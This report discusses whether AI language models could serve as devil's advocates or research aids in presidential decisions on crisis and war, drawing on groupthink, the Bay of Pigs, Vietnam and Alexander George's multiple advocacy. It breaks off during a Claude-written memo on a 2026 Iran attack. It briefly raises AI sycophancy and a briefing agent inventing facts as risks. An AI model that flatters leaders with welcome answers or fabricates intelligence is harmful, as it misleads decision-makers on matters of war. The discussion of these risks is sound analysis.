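# AI as devil's advocate in cabinet decisions on crisis and war

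## Why leaders want dissent, and the forms it has taken

Heads of government usually decide on crisis and war with a few advisers, in secret and in a hurry, and those advisers often keep their doubts to themselves. Governments have long known about this problem, and some have tried to build disagreement into the process, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view even if they share it. AI systems can now read an intelligence assessment and argue with it in ordinary language, which raises the question of whether they could supply the disagreement that advisers withhold.

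A good deal of the answer turns on why they withhold it.

### Why advisers stay silent

The simplest reason officials withhold dissent is the risk to their careers. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a case from early 2025, when Curlee worked on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the US president. The White House wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The National Intelligence Council, the most senior analytic body in US intelligence, concluded that it had not. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. He refused, and Gabbard had him walked out of the building. Curlee openly criticizes the administration, but she grants that its review of an older assessment, on Russian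 election interference, found real faults. The administration maintains that it is restoring objectivity to intelligence work. Whoever was right about the gang, other analysts learned that standing by an unwelcome finding could damage their careers. A later essay in Lawfare, the national security law website that also published Curlee's article, called the silence of officials caught up in the purge "the rational response" to a job market that makes speaking up ruinous.

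Deference can suppress dissent even without a threat. Curlee gives an example of her own deference from 2005, when she was a junior analyst in Baghdad. An hour before a call with the president, a four-star general sat down at her laptop, deleted the graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest, which she did.

An adviser who attacks a plan that colleagues have spent months on may look soft or tiresome, even if loyal, and in a group of eight or ten people everyone notices who objected. Secrecy also reduces the number of possible objectors, since few people know about the plan and the specialists who could find its flaws may not be among them. Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security says in *Shattering the Echo Chamber* (2025) that security institutions reward conformity and tend to resist the teams they set up to challenge them.

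The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a further cause, which he called groupthink. Members of a cohesive group like and trust one another, and they want to stay in agreement so much that they stop examining the plan critically. Janis modelled the word on Orwell's "doublethink" and, as The Psychologist recounts, applied it to American disasters including Pearl Harbor, the escalation in Vietnam and the Bay of Pigs.

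In April 1961, some 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to bring down Fidel Castro, and the invasion failed within days. "How could I have been so stupid, to let them go ahead?" President Kennedy asked afterwards. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), a Harvard teaching case, traces what happened to the objections. A military committee reviewed the plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and was rather pessimistic. The Chiefs thought it was not their place to criticise another agency's operation, and their report gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". The general who led the committee later said that its members had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy's people took it as an endorsement. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian new to the White House, wrote a memo against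 the invasion in February and then went quiet, since pressing on would only have earned him a "name as a nuisance". Chester Bowles, the number two at the State Department, learned of the plan only in late March, when he sat in at a meeting for his superior, Dean Rusk. He gave Rusk a harsh memo against it, but Rusk went on offering gentle warnings.

Critics have long attacked the evidence for groupthink. Janis chose his historical cases because they ended badly, and psychologists who tried to reproduce the effect in the laboratory got mixed results. Even the Bay of Pigs fits the theory only in part. Kennedy's team had been in office for less than three months, which is little time to become the close-knit group the theory assumes, and most of the silences that Bates and Rosenbloom describe have simpler causes: low rank, a narrow idea of one's job, and fear of looking timid.

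The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a group has talked itself into agreement, one person with permission to object may be enough to restart the argument. If the problem was that Bowles could not get his objections past Rusk, a second objector in Bowles's position would have changed nothing, and dissenters would still have needed a route to the president. Kennedy, at least, was still asking questions as late as March 29, when he pressed the CIA's Richard Bissell on whether Cubans would really side with the invaders. A leader who punishes unwelcome findings has a different problem, and it is hard to see how any number of objections, from people or machines, would solve it.

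### Four forms of dissent

Arrangements for dissent differ in who speaks, whether the speaker believes the objection, and what access the speaker has to the person deciding.

An authentic dissenter is an adviser who believes the view they argue, as Bowles did. Their post determines their access, which for Bowles was a memo to his boss.

A devil's advocate is assigned to disagree and may privately agree with everyone else. The advocate's access depends on the terms of the appointment. Israeli military intelligence made the job permanent after the surprise attack of 1973, giving it to a small unit whose only task is to object.

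In what intelligence agencies call competitive analysis, a competing team gets the same evidence as the official analysts and writes its own conclusions. The team's members may believe everything they write, and their views reach the leader in a rival report. In 1976, the outside experts of Team B wrote such a report reassessing Soviet strategy.

Multiple advocacy, a term from the political scientist Alexander George, is a system in which the leader hears a debate among advisers who actually hold different views. All of them have access to the leader, and an official George called the custodian manages the debate, keeping it balanced and complete without pushing a policy.

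Institutions combine these forms of dissent. Curlee writes that a US directive on analytic standards requires the intelligence agencies to provide dissent channels, footnotes for minority views and competitive analysis. These measures did not protect the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council. The Vanderbilt institute wants permanent "red teams" to attack plans as an adversary would, and it accordingly puts as much weight on independence and direct access to senior leaders as on the quality of the critique.

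Machine dissent means objections or rival assessments that an AI system produces and staff put before decision-makers. It could take the place of the devil's advocate or the competing team, or inform a debate among human advisers. Its obvious attraction is that a machine has no security clearance or future job to lose. But the people who write its instructions, choose what it may read and decide who sees its output do have careers to worry about.

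### What a language model would do in the role

The AI in this report is a language model, a system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can answer questions and argue in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. A model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

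Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue for caution because these systems work by prediction. In their view, the systems do not seek the truth, deliberate or understand, and one that produces a falsehood is doing exactly what its designers built it to do. This is a fair warning against mistaking a fluent answer for a considered judgment, but it leaves out current models' later training, a good part of which rewards correct answers. It also doesn't settle whether a particular objection is any good. A reader can check an objection against the evidence without knowing what, if anything, went on inside the system that produced it.

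The job is easy to picture with the Bay of Pigs plan as it stood in late March 1961. Staff would give the model the CIA's plan, the Joint Chiefs' comments and the intelligence on Cuba. The model would begin by stating the plan's assumptions, the things that have to be true for it to work:

- The landing takes Castro by surprise.
- Many Cubans rise against him (Bissell was counting on active support from a quarter of the population).
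- If the landing goes badly, the exiles can slip away into the mountains and join the guerrillas.
- The American hand stays hidden.

The AI would then argue the opposite from the same file. CIA analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro had massive popular support. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp had put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15. Kennedy had asked for a quieter landing site than the original one, and the new site lay among swamps, eighty miles from the mountains. Bates and Rosenbloom found that nobody pointed this out to him, though a map would have shown it.

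Last, the model would propose warning signs that should make the president reconsider if they appeared before the landing date. An obvious one would be a newspaper report revealing the training camp, and *The New York Times* had published such a report in January.

The example makes AI look better than it should, because anyone writing it today knows how the invasion ended. Any language model's training data also includes the outcome, so famous fiascos are a poor test of what a model would have come up with at the time. Still, the government's own files contained the material for a strong objection, and somebody had to read it, put it together and write it down. Language models do that sort of work quickly and can repeat it whenever the plan changes.

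### How far AI has already come in

Erskine and Miller note that AI has so far influenced decisions on war mostly indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. US officials are pressing for wider use. In January 2026, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) pointed to GenAI.mil, the US military's new AI service, and to news reports that senior Army officials had begun using AI in their decisions. In June, a presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with the companies that make it, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, soon argued that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, as reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Earlier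 in the year, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI's help, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *TIME* magazine's account of an Oval Office meeting in December 2025 at which President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and an official who was present said that Grok predicted many would celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote to Trump in October to ask whether he really takes such advice, but they were relying on the same press reports, and no evidence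 has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, as *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) noted. If the account is right, Trump asked Grok for a forecast, on a question that invited a welcome answer, rather than using it as a devil's advocate.

### Three positions and five questions

There are roughly three views on what AI should do here. One is that it should strengthen debate among human advisers. They would use the model to find evidence for the weaker side or to spot an option that has dropped off the list, but would still do the arguing themselves.

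Others would have the AI play devil's advocate and present its objections to the leader. DiNapoli's design comes close to this. He imagines a "Presidential Model" made up of separate AI agents, one of which might exist solely to red-team the president's options.

The third camp distrusts machine dissent altogether. Its members point to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, which DiNapoli himself admits could create "a dangerous echo chamber" at the top of government. Erskine and Miller fear instead that leaders will treat the machine's output as reasoned judgment and hand it a responsibility that belongs to them.

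These camps disagree about values to some extent, but mostly they are making different bets on five questions of fact.

1. Does standing dissent get heard? An office that objects to everything may end up as background noise, and a machine that objects to everything, at no cost, could get there faster.
2. Do opposing teams judge better? A second assessment is worth having if it corrects the errors of the original. It may just bring in errors of its own, with more confidence.
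3. Do appointed dissenters help groups decide? Everyone in the room knows that a devil's advocate is playing a part, and an AI in that role can hardly be mistaken for a colleague who has staked a reputation on the objection.
4. Can a language model disagree independently and well? It would have to hold out against the user's evident wishes and find the flaws that matter, and it would have to do this from much the same documents that misled the analysts.
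5. Do leaders heed a machine more or less than a person? Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice with too little scrutiny, would give a bad objection too much force. Algorithm aversion, discounting advice because it comes from a machine, would let a leader wave away a good one.

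## Using AI to support a managed debate among human advisers

On the first of the three views, objections should come from advisers who believe them. An adviser who thinks a war will go badly can answer the president's questions, will keep arguing the point after the meeting, and has a reputation at stake. AI would do the preparatory work for the argument. This view extends multiple advocacy, the system Alexander George developed at Stanford in the early 1970s.

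### George's system

Government departments fight over foreign policy. A president can pull decisions into the White House or accept whatever the departments agree on through bargaining. George (1972) proposed multiple advocacy as a middle course in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*.

This leaves the president with three tasks. The first is to make sure every option worth considering has an advocate. The second is to even out the advocates' resources, since a department with more analysts or better information can win an argument for that reason alone. The third is to catch failures in the process, which George called malfunctions, before they distort the choice.

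George counted more than staff as resources. The notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* also list access to the president, allies in Congress and the press, and responsibility for carrying out the policy. That responsibility gives a department more influence before anyone has heard its case.

George set three conditions for multiple advocacy. No advocate may be badly outmatched in influence, competence, information, analytic help or bargaining skill. The president, or someone with presidential authority, must take enough part to regulate the debate. There must also be time for give-and-take, which is the difficult condition in decisions about war. George admitted that crises strain multiple advocacy just when leaders need it most. Even feeling rushed harms deliberation. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*,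 describe an experiment in which two groups had the same time for a task, but the experimenters told one to hurry. That group came up with fewer options and gave less thought to consequences.

Presidents have little time to referee, so George wanted the national security adviser, who runs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), to serve as custodian. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, reproduces George's list of the custodian's six tasks:

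- balance resources among the people taking part;
- strengthen the weaker advocates;
- recruit new advisers to argue for unpopular options;
- open extra channels of information, so that nobody depends on just one;
- arrange independent checks of premises and options where necessary;
- watch the process for dangerous malfunctions and put them right.

George also argued that the custodian should not advise the president on policy, defend policy in public, guard the president's personal power, or carry out decisions. A custodian who favours one policy has a reason to let a paper supporting a rival policy arrive late. Burke calls the custodian's list of tasks an ideal that no national security adviser has fully met, and every adviser since Eisenhower's day has pushed policies to some degree.

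George found his nine malfunctions by going back over American decisions about whether to make a commitment, intervene or escalate.

1. The president and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and what to do about it. Nobody tests the first reading of events.
2. The advisers disagree, but over too narrow a range. They may argue about how to bomb and never about whether to.
3. An unpopular option has no advocate. Everyone knows it exists, and nobody wants to be its friend.
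4. The advisers settle their differences among themselves and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. The president never learns what the argument was about.
5. The advisers agree in private that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody says so to the president. In early November 1950 Truman's advisers dreaded a Chinese entry into the Korean War, and they considered changing General MacArthur's orders without acting on it.
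6. The president depends on a single channel of information. In the Dominican crisis of 1965, Washington sent an envoy to get a second view of events only after it had decided to intervene openly.
7. Only a plan's own advocates have checked its assumptions. They are the people least likely to find the flaw.
8. An adviser voices doubts, and the president does not ask a qualified group to look into them. The doubts then count as one more opinion.
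9. A consensus impresses the president, who does not ask how firm it is or how the advisers reached it. Kennedy took the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs for support in much this way.

Most of these can occur in a room where people disagree freely. Counting the dissenters therefore tells a president very little.

### George Ball, the dissenter everyone expected

George Ball held the job at the State Department that Chester Bowles had held during the Bay of Pigs, and he was far more successful than Bowles at getting a hearing. In October 1964 he wrote a long memo attacking the assumptions behind American policy in Vietnam. The memo didn't reach President Johnson until February, but after that Ball argued his case to the president in person. He was still arguing in July 1965, when Johnson raised the American force from 75,000 to 125,000.

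Ball believed what he said, but the White House described him as its devil's advocate, which made a senior official's judgment seem like a role he was playing. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the same administration, later described how this "domesticated" him. Colleagues invited Ball to give his view at intervals, which let him feel he had done his duty and let them feel they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued. George called Thomson's account sobering.

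Vice President Hubert Humphrey also failed to change the policy, and he was treated more harshly than Ball, who kept his seat. According to a former Air Force official whom George cites, Humphrey made a last attempt to stop the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965. The White House received his views coldly and shut him out of its inner councils for some months, until he decided to go along with the administration.

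George's system would have sent Ball's warnings to a group qualified to check them. That might have helped, depending on what Johnson wanted. Thomson thought the advisers converged on bombing even though Johnson had asked for all the options. Other accounts suggest Johnson told them more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If so, he had already limited the options they could debate, and a better research staff for Ball would not have changed that.

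### Destler's objections

I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution anticipated this kind of problem in *Comment* (Destler, 1972), a short reply on the "limits and costs" of multiple advocacy. He complained that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but had paid very little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to play it. George's model was Robert Cutler, who had run the NSC process for Eisenhower, but Destler thought Cutler had much less influence than George's custodian would need. The custodian would have to draw power from the president's confidence. Officials usually win that confidence by giving the president good advice, but George had forbidden the custodian to advise the president.

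Open debate also has drawbacks for the president. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, who said that choosing between conflicting advice also means choosing between advisers. A president will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose pride is at stake. Open debate makes this worse because everyone present sees who lost, so a president may have sensible reasons to avoid it. The trouble continues after the decision. Destler also quotes Henry Kissinger, who called it "nonsense" to believe that departments consistently follow a presidential order, and who spent much of his time making sure that they did. George's custodian would have had to leave enforcement to others.

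The *American Political Science Review* (1972) printed a rejoinder from George straight after Destler's comment. George had already partly answered the point about bruised advisers in his original article. He acknowledged in its notes that the quality of a decision can conflict with its acceptance by the people who must carry it out, and he agreed that quality should weigh heavily when the decision is strategic and irreversible, most obviously in war. He wrote less about leverage. The article makes the custodian clearly responsible for the process, but that responsibility does not guarantee power over it.

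Later writers have mostly agreed with Destler that much depends on the president. The Center for American Progress (2017) reports the view of Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's second national security adviser: "Presidents get the national security process they deserve." Destler and Daalder (2009) note that McGeorge Bundy became a trusted honest broker under Kennedy but was uncomfortable under Johnson, who wanted something else from him. David Mitchell, who compared presidents' advisory systems, found that presidents seldom change a system once it is running. Multiple advocacy assumes that presidents will adapt to a process that may not suit how they think.

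### What happened when presidents tried it

Jimmy Carter's decision-making in his first two years as president was close enough to George's system to test it. *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (Moens, 1988) examined four decisions from that time: the proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran.

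Moens thought the basic principles were sound but that several of the rules did not hold up. George had designed the system to produce a range of options, but it did not do so when Carter's advisers already agreed. In such cases the custodian could help by joining the argument, which George had prohibited. Moens also thought the bans on diplomacy and public speaking were too strict. He attributed the system's breakdown more narrowly to the custodian, who stopped caring whether information flowed freely and whether the other advisers could take part.

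The custodian was Zbigniew Brzezinski, and *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens 1990) traces his change from broker to advocate through the same four cases. The official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997* judges his role as a public advocate more harshly than Moens does, and says it worsened already difficult relations with the State Department. Moens wanted presidents to appoint advisers with different views and to insist on hearing every dispute among them, so his remedies again depend on the president.

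Thirty years after George's original article, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (George and Stern, 2002) reviewed three decades of research in political science and psychology. George and Stern concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and exposed avoidable errors, but that administrations had applied the system unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate. They were less favorable to devil's advocacy, which they found gave some help against conformity but ran into serious difficulties in practice. Because George invented multiple advocacy, the admission that it is hard to evaluate deserves at least as much attention as the praise.

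Some of the supporting studies compare presidents. Burke and Fred Greenstein compared Eisenhower's decision on Indochina in 1954 with Johnson's escalation in 1965, and found honest brokerage, a looser version of the custodian's work, only under Eisenhower. Two wider comparisons, of nineteen cases and of ten, found the fewest symptoms of bad decision-making under Eisenhower. These findings rely heavily on one president. Eisenhower had run enormous staffs in wartime and liked formal process, and his record may owe as much to that as to the arrangement.

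Kennedy's record allows a better comparison because the president is the same in both cases. Two of George's students checked how Kennedy handled the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis against a psychologist's rules for leading a problem-solving group, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution. They found that he broke most of the rules in the first crisis and acted in line with them in the second, eighteen months later. By then he also had more experience and the failure at the Bay of Pigs to learn from.

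Managed debate can also produce too much disagreement. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016) describes groups with so many competing views that they cannot decide. This would be a bigger worry if the objections came from software that can keep producing them indefinitely.

### What AI could take over

The most developed plan for putting AI into this process is *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*. Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote it for the incoming Trump administration. They wanted the outgoing and incoming teams to archive the NSC's decision memos and its "summaries of conclusions", the short records of what each meeting decided. A language model tuned on these documents and given new intelligence estimates would summarise past debates,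 draft questions for the departments and help produce a list of options. Staff could also use it to generate scenarios and stress-test a strategy. Jensen and Macias say that vendors could already build such a system, and that it would not replace the experts.

The plan describes a tool but reports no trial of one. The tool's source material also makes it less useful for supporting dissent. Summaries of conclusions record what the group decided, and they might give an official in Ball's position half a line. A model trained on hundreds of them would have much more material on the arguments that won than on those that lost.

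AI can help most easily by doing research for the weaker side. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers argued vigorously over whether to bomb in support of the French at Dien Bien Phu. George thought multiple advocacy had worked unusually well, but noted that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their arguments. The Army's detailed study of what intervention would involve seems to have arrived formally only after Eisenhower had decided. A language model can write a first draft of such a study overnight, which also makes George's condition about time easier to meet.

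The stronger department will have the same model. It will gain less from it, because it already had people to do the work, but it may hold secret material that the weaker department's model cannot read. Equalizing resources would then require equal access to files, which only the White House can order. Making a department better at analysis also does not guarantee that it will tell the president more of what it knows. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a formal model of leaders and their advisers, implies that in many circumstances more competent advisers give less informative advice.

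A model could also look for missing options, which would address the failure that Moens found when Carter's advisers agreed. The documents often contain clues. Departments tend to present the option they want alongside two that nobody would choose, and a reader with no stake in the matter can notice this. Sometimes the whole question is missing. George cites Destler's account of how Nixon came to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted them, but for years the issue never reached a president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would take the political risk of raising it. A formal review ordered by the White House helped bring it to the president. A model could raise such questions without putting anyone's career at risk, provided that someone had asked it to look for them.

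George's notes describe another role that AI could support, the generalist. Experts tend to tacitly agree not to challenge one another's expertise, and a generalist can break that agreement by asking naive questions. Officials could try such questions on a model in private, then ask the good ones aloud.

Keeping a record of objections is more routine work for an AI, but it might matter more. The record would list each objection, who raised it, who replied and with what evidence, and whether it was still open. Ball's colleagues could hear him out and move on, but they would have found that harder if a record had listed his forecasts and shown that no one had answered them.

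Keeping that record overlaps with the custodian's own job. A model could detect from the paperwork alone that four reports rest on a single source, that only the sponsoring agency has tested a plan's assumptions, or that "not too good" has become "a fair chance" between drafts. It could do little about advisers who agree too readily in conversation, or who share a worry privately and never write it down. Researchers have tried AI as a facilitator in laboratory groups, but those groups did not include cabinet secretaries.

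### An invented decision

Suppose drones from a hostile state have killed eleven sailors on an American destroyer. The president wants to decide within six days whether to bomb the factory that makes the drones. The Defense Department supports bombing it, and the State Department, which has four people on its desk for the country, is opposed.

On the first day the custodian gives the model the three option papers, which propose the strike, a much larger air campaign, and no response at all. The model flags the second and third as apparent padding. It then lists courses of action that officials mention in cables but that appear in none of the papers, such as intercepting the imported engines at sea before they reach the factory. The custodian asks around and finds an admiral who has preferred interception all along but kept quiet once the department settled on the strike. The admiral gets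 a place on the agenda. This is better than assigning someone to argue for interception, because the admiral knows how to do it and would be answerable for the result.

State's four people spend that night on the strike itself. Defense estimates that it would halt production for a year. State's team asks the model what that estimate depends on, and the model traces it to a four-month-old assessment, which assumed that the factory stores its engines on site. A newer report mentions trucks leaving at night. One team member calls the analyst who wrote it and learns that the trucks were probably moving engines to a second site. If so, the strike might halt production for only six weeks. State now has an objection that a person has checked and will defend.

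The departments' deputies meet on the third day. Defense answers State's question about captured pilots by proposing to use missiles. Defense has no answer to the question about the engines and promises to look into it. The model records both exchanges and marks the second as unresolved.

By the fifth day, a draft for the president states that the departments broadly expect the strike to set production back "significantly". The model compares the draft with the record and flags that it omits the question about the engines. The model cannot detect whether somebody settled the question by telephone, so the custodian checks and finds that nobody did. The custodian then puts the question at the top of the president's page, with the names of the State official who asked it and the Defense planner who is supposed to answer it.

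The president may still order the strike, perhaps to show that killing American sailors brings retaliation. But the president would know that the strike might gain only six weeks, and would have heard about an alternative from an officer ready to carry it out.

The conditions in this example favor the software. Everything that mattered left a trace in a document, the model raised one important point rather than thirty trivial ones, and the secretary of defense did not get the president's approval in private on the second evening. A former official, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Empowering the New National Security Advisor*, recalls several times when cabinet members got a decision from the president that way before consulting the national security adviser.

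### Whether software can have standing

If the Defense planner ignores the open question about the engines, a custodian whom the president trusts can hold back the paper or tell the president in person why it isn't ready, whereas software can only repeat the question. Destler doubted that even Cutler, who saw Eisenhower regularly, had enough influence for the custodian's job.

Standing also depends on trust among the advisers. Brent Scowcroft, who was national security adviser to two presidents, told Burke that the job begins with convincing the NSC's members that their views will reach the president honestly. He said they will accept that the adviser has opinions too, as long as this doesn't put their own views at a disadvantage. A cabinet secretary who suspects unfair treatment by a human adviser can confront that person, but if the adviser were a model, the suspicion would fall on whoever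 wrote its instructions.

The best reply is to keep a human custodian and give that person the AI tools. Software has no standing of its own, but a president can give it some by ordering that every decision paper arrive with a list of unanswered objections attached. The planner must then answer each objection or let the president see that it went unanswered. Such an order would most help a custodian with little personal influence, as Destler judged Cutler to be.

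The record would also let the other advisers check on the custodian. Moens blamed the failure under Carter on a custodian who stopped caring whether information and people got through. If every senior adviser could have read the record, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance could have checked whether his objections had reached Carter. A shared record would also make the custodian's own opinions less of a problem. Anthony Lake, Bill Clinton's first national security adviser, pushed his own plan for ending the war in Bosnia as hard as he could in 1995, but he told Burke that everybody else's views were there too, which the other advisers could have confirmed from a shared record.

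This reply depends on the president giving the order and sticking to it. In May 2025, President Trump made Marco Rubio national security adviser while Rubio was still secretary of state, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025). Only Kissinger had previously held both posts at once. In George's terms, the custodian of the debate had become one of its advocates. The other departments therefore had more reason than usual to want a record they could read for themselves, but they could not have insisted on one.

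This approach also needs advisers who are willing to have their doubts recorded. After the removal of the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, which Curlee describes, an official might well prefer that no machine keep a list of who objected to what. The custodian could leave the names out, but then the president would be reading objections that nobody has to defend.

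## Giving the devil's advocate's job to an AI

An official who won't put a doubt on the record might be glad to let an AI raise it. This possibility appeals to people who want an AI to serve as the cabinet's devil's advocate, raising objections as well as doing the research behind them.

### What a machine would bring to the job

A human devil's advocate loses some of their colleagues' goodwill with each objection, so a sensible one saves objections for important decisions. Software has no goodwill to lose, so it doesn't need to hold back. It works as well at three in the morning as at noon, and it can criticize the tenth draft of a plan as thoroughly as the first. It could also attend every meeting, if officials allowed it.

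A model can also argue several conflicting cases against a plan at once. Someone assigned to oppose an air strike usually picks one argument and gets attached to it. Within an hour, a model could write one memo arguing that the strike will fail, a second arguing that it will succeed but start a longer war, and a third arguing that it is too small to achieve anything and should be bigger. The third memo would be useful in a cautious cabinet, where the devil's advocate should argue for force.

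A model is also cheap, and cost is part of the reason human red teams declined in the US military. The Army opened a school for red-teamers in 2004, after the planning failures in Iraq, and within a decade many commands were using its methods. The school closed in 2021, and many commands gave up their standing teams. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026), who served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, blames shortages of time and resources, along with a dislike of being challenged. An AI would do much to ease the shortages.

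The White House has also had staffing gaps. According to the Middle East Institute, the Trump administration sent home 160 National Security Council staff in January 2025 and let go dozens more in May, including the senior directors for the Middle East and for Israel and Iran. These people would normally have drafted a warning about war with Iran, which began nine months after the May dismissals.

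Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, made an early case for an AI adviser of this kind. They asked a group of experts how an AI with a seat on the National Security Council would change the discussion in a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They concluded that it could challenge the favored strategy, widen the range of options and keep the group from fixing on the first option it heard, but that it could also make groupthink worse. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, someone a junior analyst would hesitate to contradict. In the workshop, though, nobody simply deferred to a hypothetical assistant that recommended military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and to check its advice against that of the people in the room.

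### How the proposals would work

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired Army officers who work at the US Army Command and General Staff College, have written something close to a job description. In Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) they propose a "Chief Skeptic", an AI whose main function is to doubt. They take its method from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who devised the "analysis of competing hypotheses", and from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasters. Applied to the question of whether Iraq had banned weapons in early 2003, it would go roughly like this:

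1. List several explanations for the situation. Saddam Hussein might have been hiding weapons, or he might have had none and been bluffing.
2. Take each piece of evidence and ask how well it fits each explanation. Saddam's obstruction of inspectors fits both, so it settles nothing. The inspectors' failure to find weapons fits the bluff better.
3. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favor.
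4. Give the conclusion as a number, such as 70 percent, and refuse words like "likely".

Woolley and McConnell call the last function a "calibration governor". A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the things they rate as 70 percent likely actually happen.

Their claim that the Chief Skeptic would have "systematically dismantled" the case for Iraqi weapons is too confident. The method does require listing the possibility that Iraq was bluffing, which would have helped a good deal in 2003. But its result depends on the evidence entered in the table, and the file on Iraq included an informant's invented account of mobile germ-weapon laboratories. A model that accepted the account would have counted it as evidence against a bluff.

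Woolley and McConnell's argument about numbers has a similar weakness. They say that demanding a probability of disaster would have made the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* nearly impossible to defend, but NASA already had estimates. Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A skeptic that insisted on a figure could have been given the managers' figure. Tetlock's forecasters earn trust because somebody scores them over hundreds of questions, and a cabinet makes too few decisions about war for its estimates to be tested that way.

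Woolley and McConnell do not specify which files the Chief Skeptic would read, and they report no trial of it. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, is more specific about the data. In his Presidential Model, the president would use a single interface, the "hub", connected to separate AI agents, each working from its own streams of classified and unclassified data. Developers could divide the agents by department, giving the president AI counterparts to State, Defense and Treasury, but this would not guarantee that any agent had the job of objecting. They could instead divide them by task, with one agent for briefings, another for legal analysis and a red-teaming agent whose job would be to object.

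DiNapoli prefers several agents to one because errors would spread less easily and investigators could tell which agent did what. If the briefing agent invents a fact about an adversary, agents that search other files may never come across it. Separating the agents protects the devil's advocate less than the others, because it has to read the briefing to attack it and will see the invented fact there. The separation then helps only if the devil's advocate checks the fact against its own files.

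DiNapoli thinks that some of the president's questions and the model's answers might count as presidential records, and that Congress could make funding depend on keeping them. If these records were kept, a president who overrode the red-team agent would leave written proof of having been warned. Knowing this, a president might take the warning more seriously, or might switch the agent off.

The philosopher Karina Vold makes a broader case for AI in decisions to use force, but does not call for a dedicated objector. *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* (Vold, 2024) argues that AI could improve leaders' memory, planning and ability to model other minds. Vold has since applied the argument to the senior commanders who advise governments on going to war. Commanders rely heavily on intuition, and Vold wants AI to improve it. A system could sort through information on terrain, weather and forces to rank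 the possible courses of action, so that staff develop fewer of them. It could help commanders picture how a campaign might unfold, including how the enemy might deceive them. Wearable devices could warn them when they are too tired to think well.

Helping a commander picture the campaign comes closest to dissent, because it could show a future that the plan left out. Ranking the options could suppress dissent, because an option ranked low early on never gets a staff paper. In George's account of how decisions go wrong, a recurring problem is that nobody develops the unpopular option. Vold describes risks, including automation bias and the loss of skills that people stop practicing, but does not weigh them against the benefits. On Vold's account, a reader could accept every benefit and still reasonably want AI kept out of these decisions.

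### A memo on war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The following month Alex de Waal, who studies conflict and famine at Tufts University, asked Anthropic's model Claude to write the memo that the national security adviser might have sent President Trump two days before the attack. He published the result with a short essay, World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*

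His prompt asked for 2,000 words on the "potential outcomes (scenarios, risks)" of joining Israel in an attack that began by assassinating the supreme leader. It told Claude to include the risks of Iranian retaliation and to rely only on material that was public on or before February 26. Claude took about four minutes. The memo, World Peace Foundation's *Risks and Scenarios* (2026), sets out four scenarios:

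| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Iran's government collapses quickly | 10–15% |
| A long regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hard-liners in firmer control | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as in Venezuela | "Speculative", no figure |

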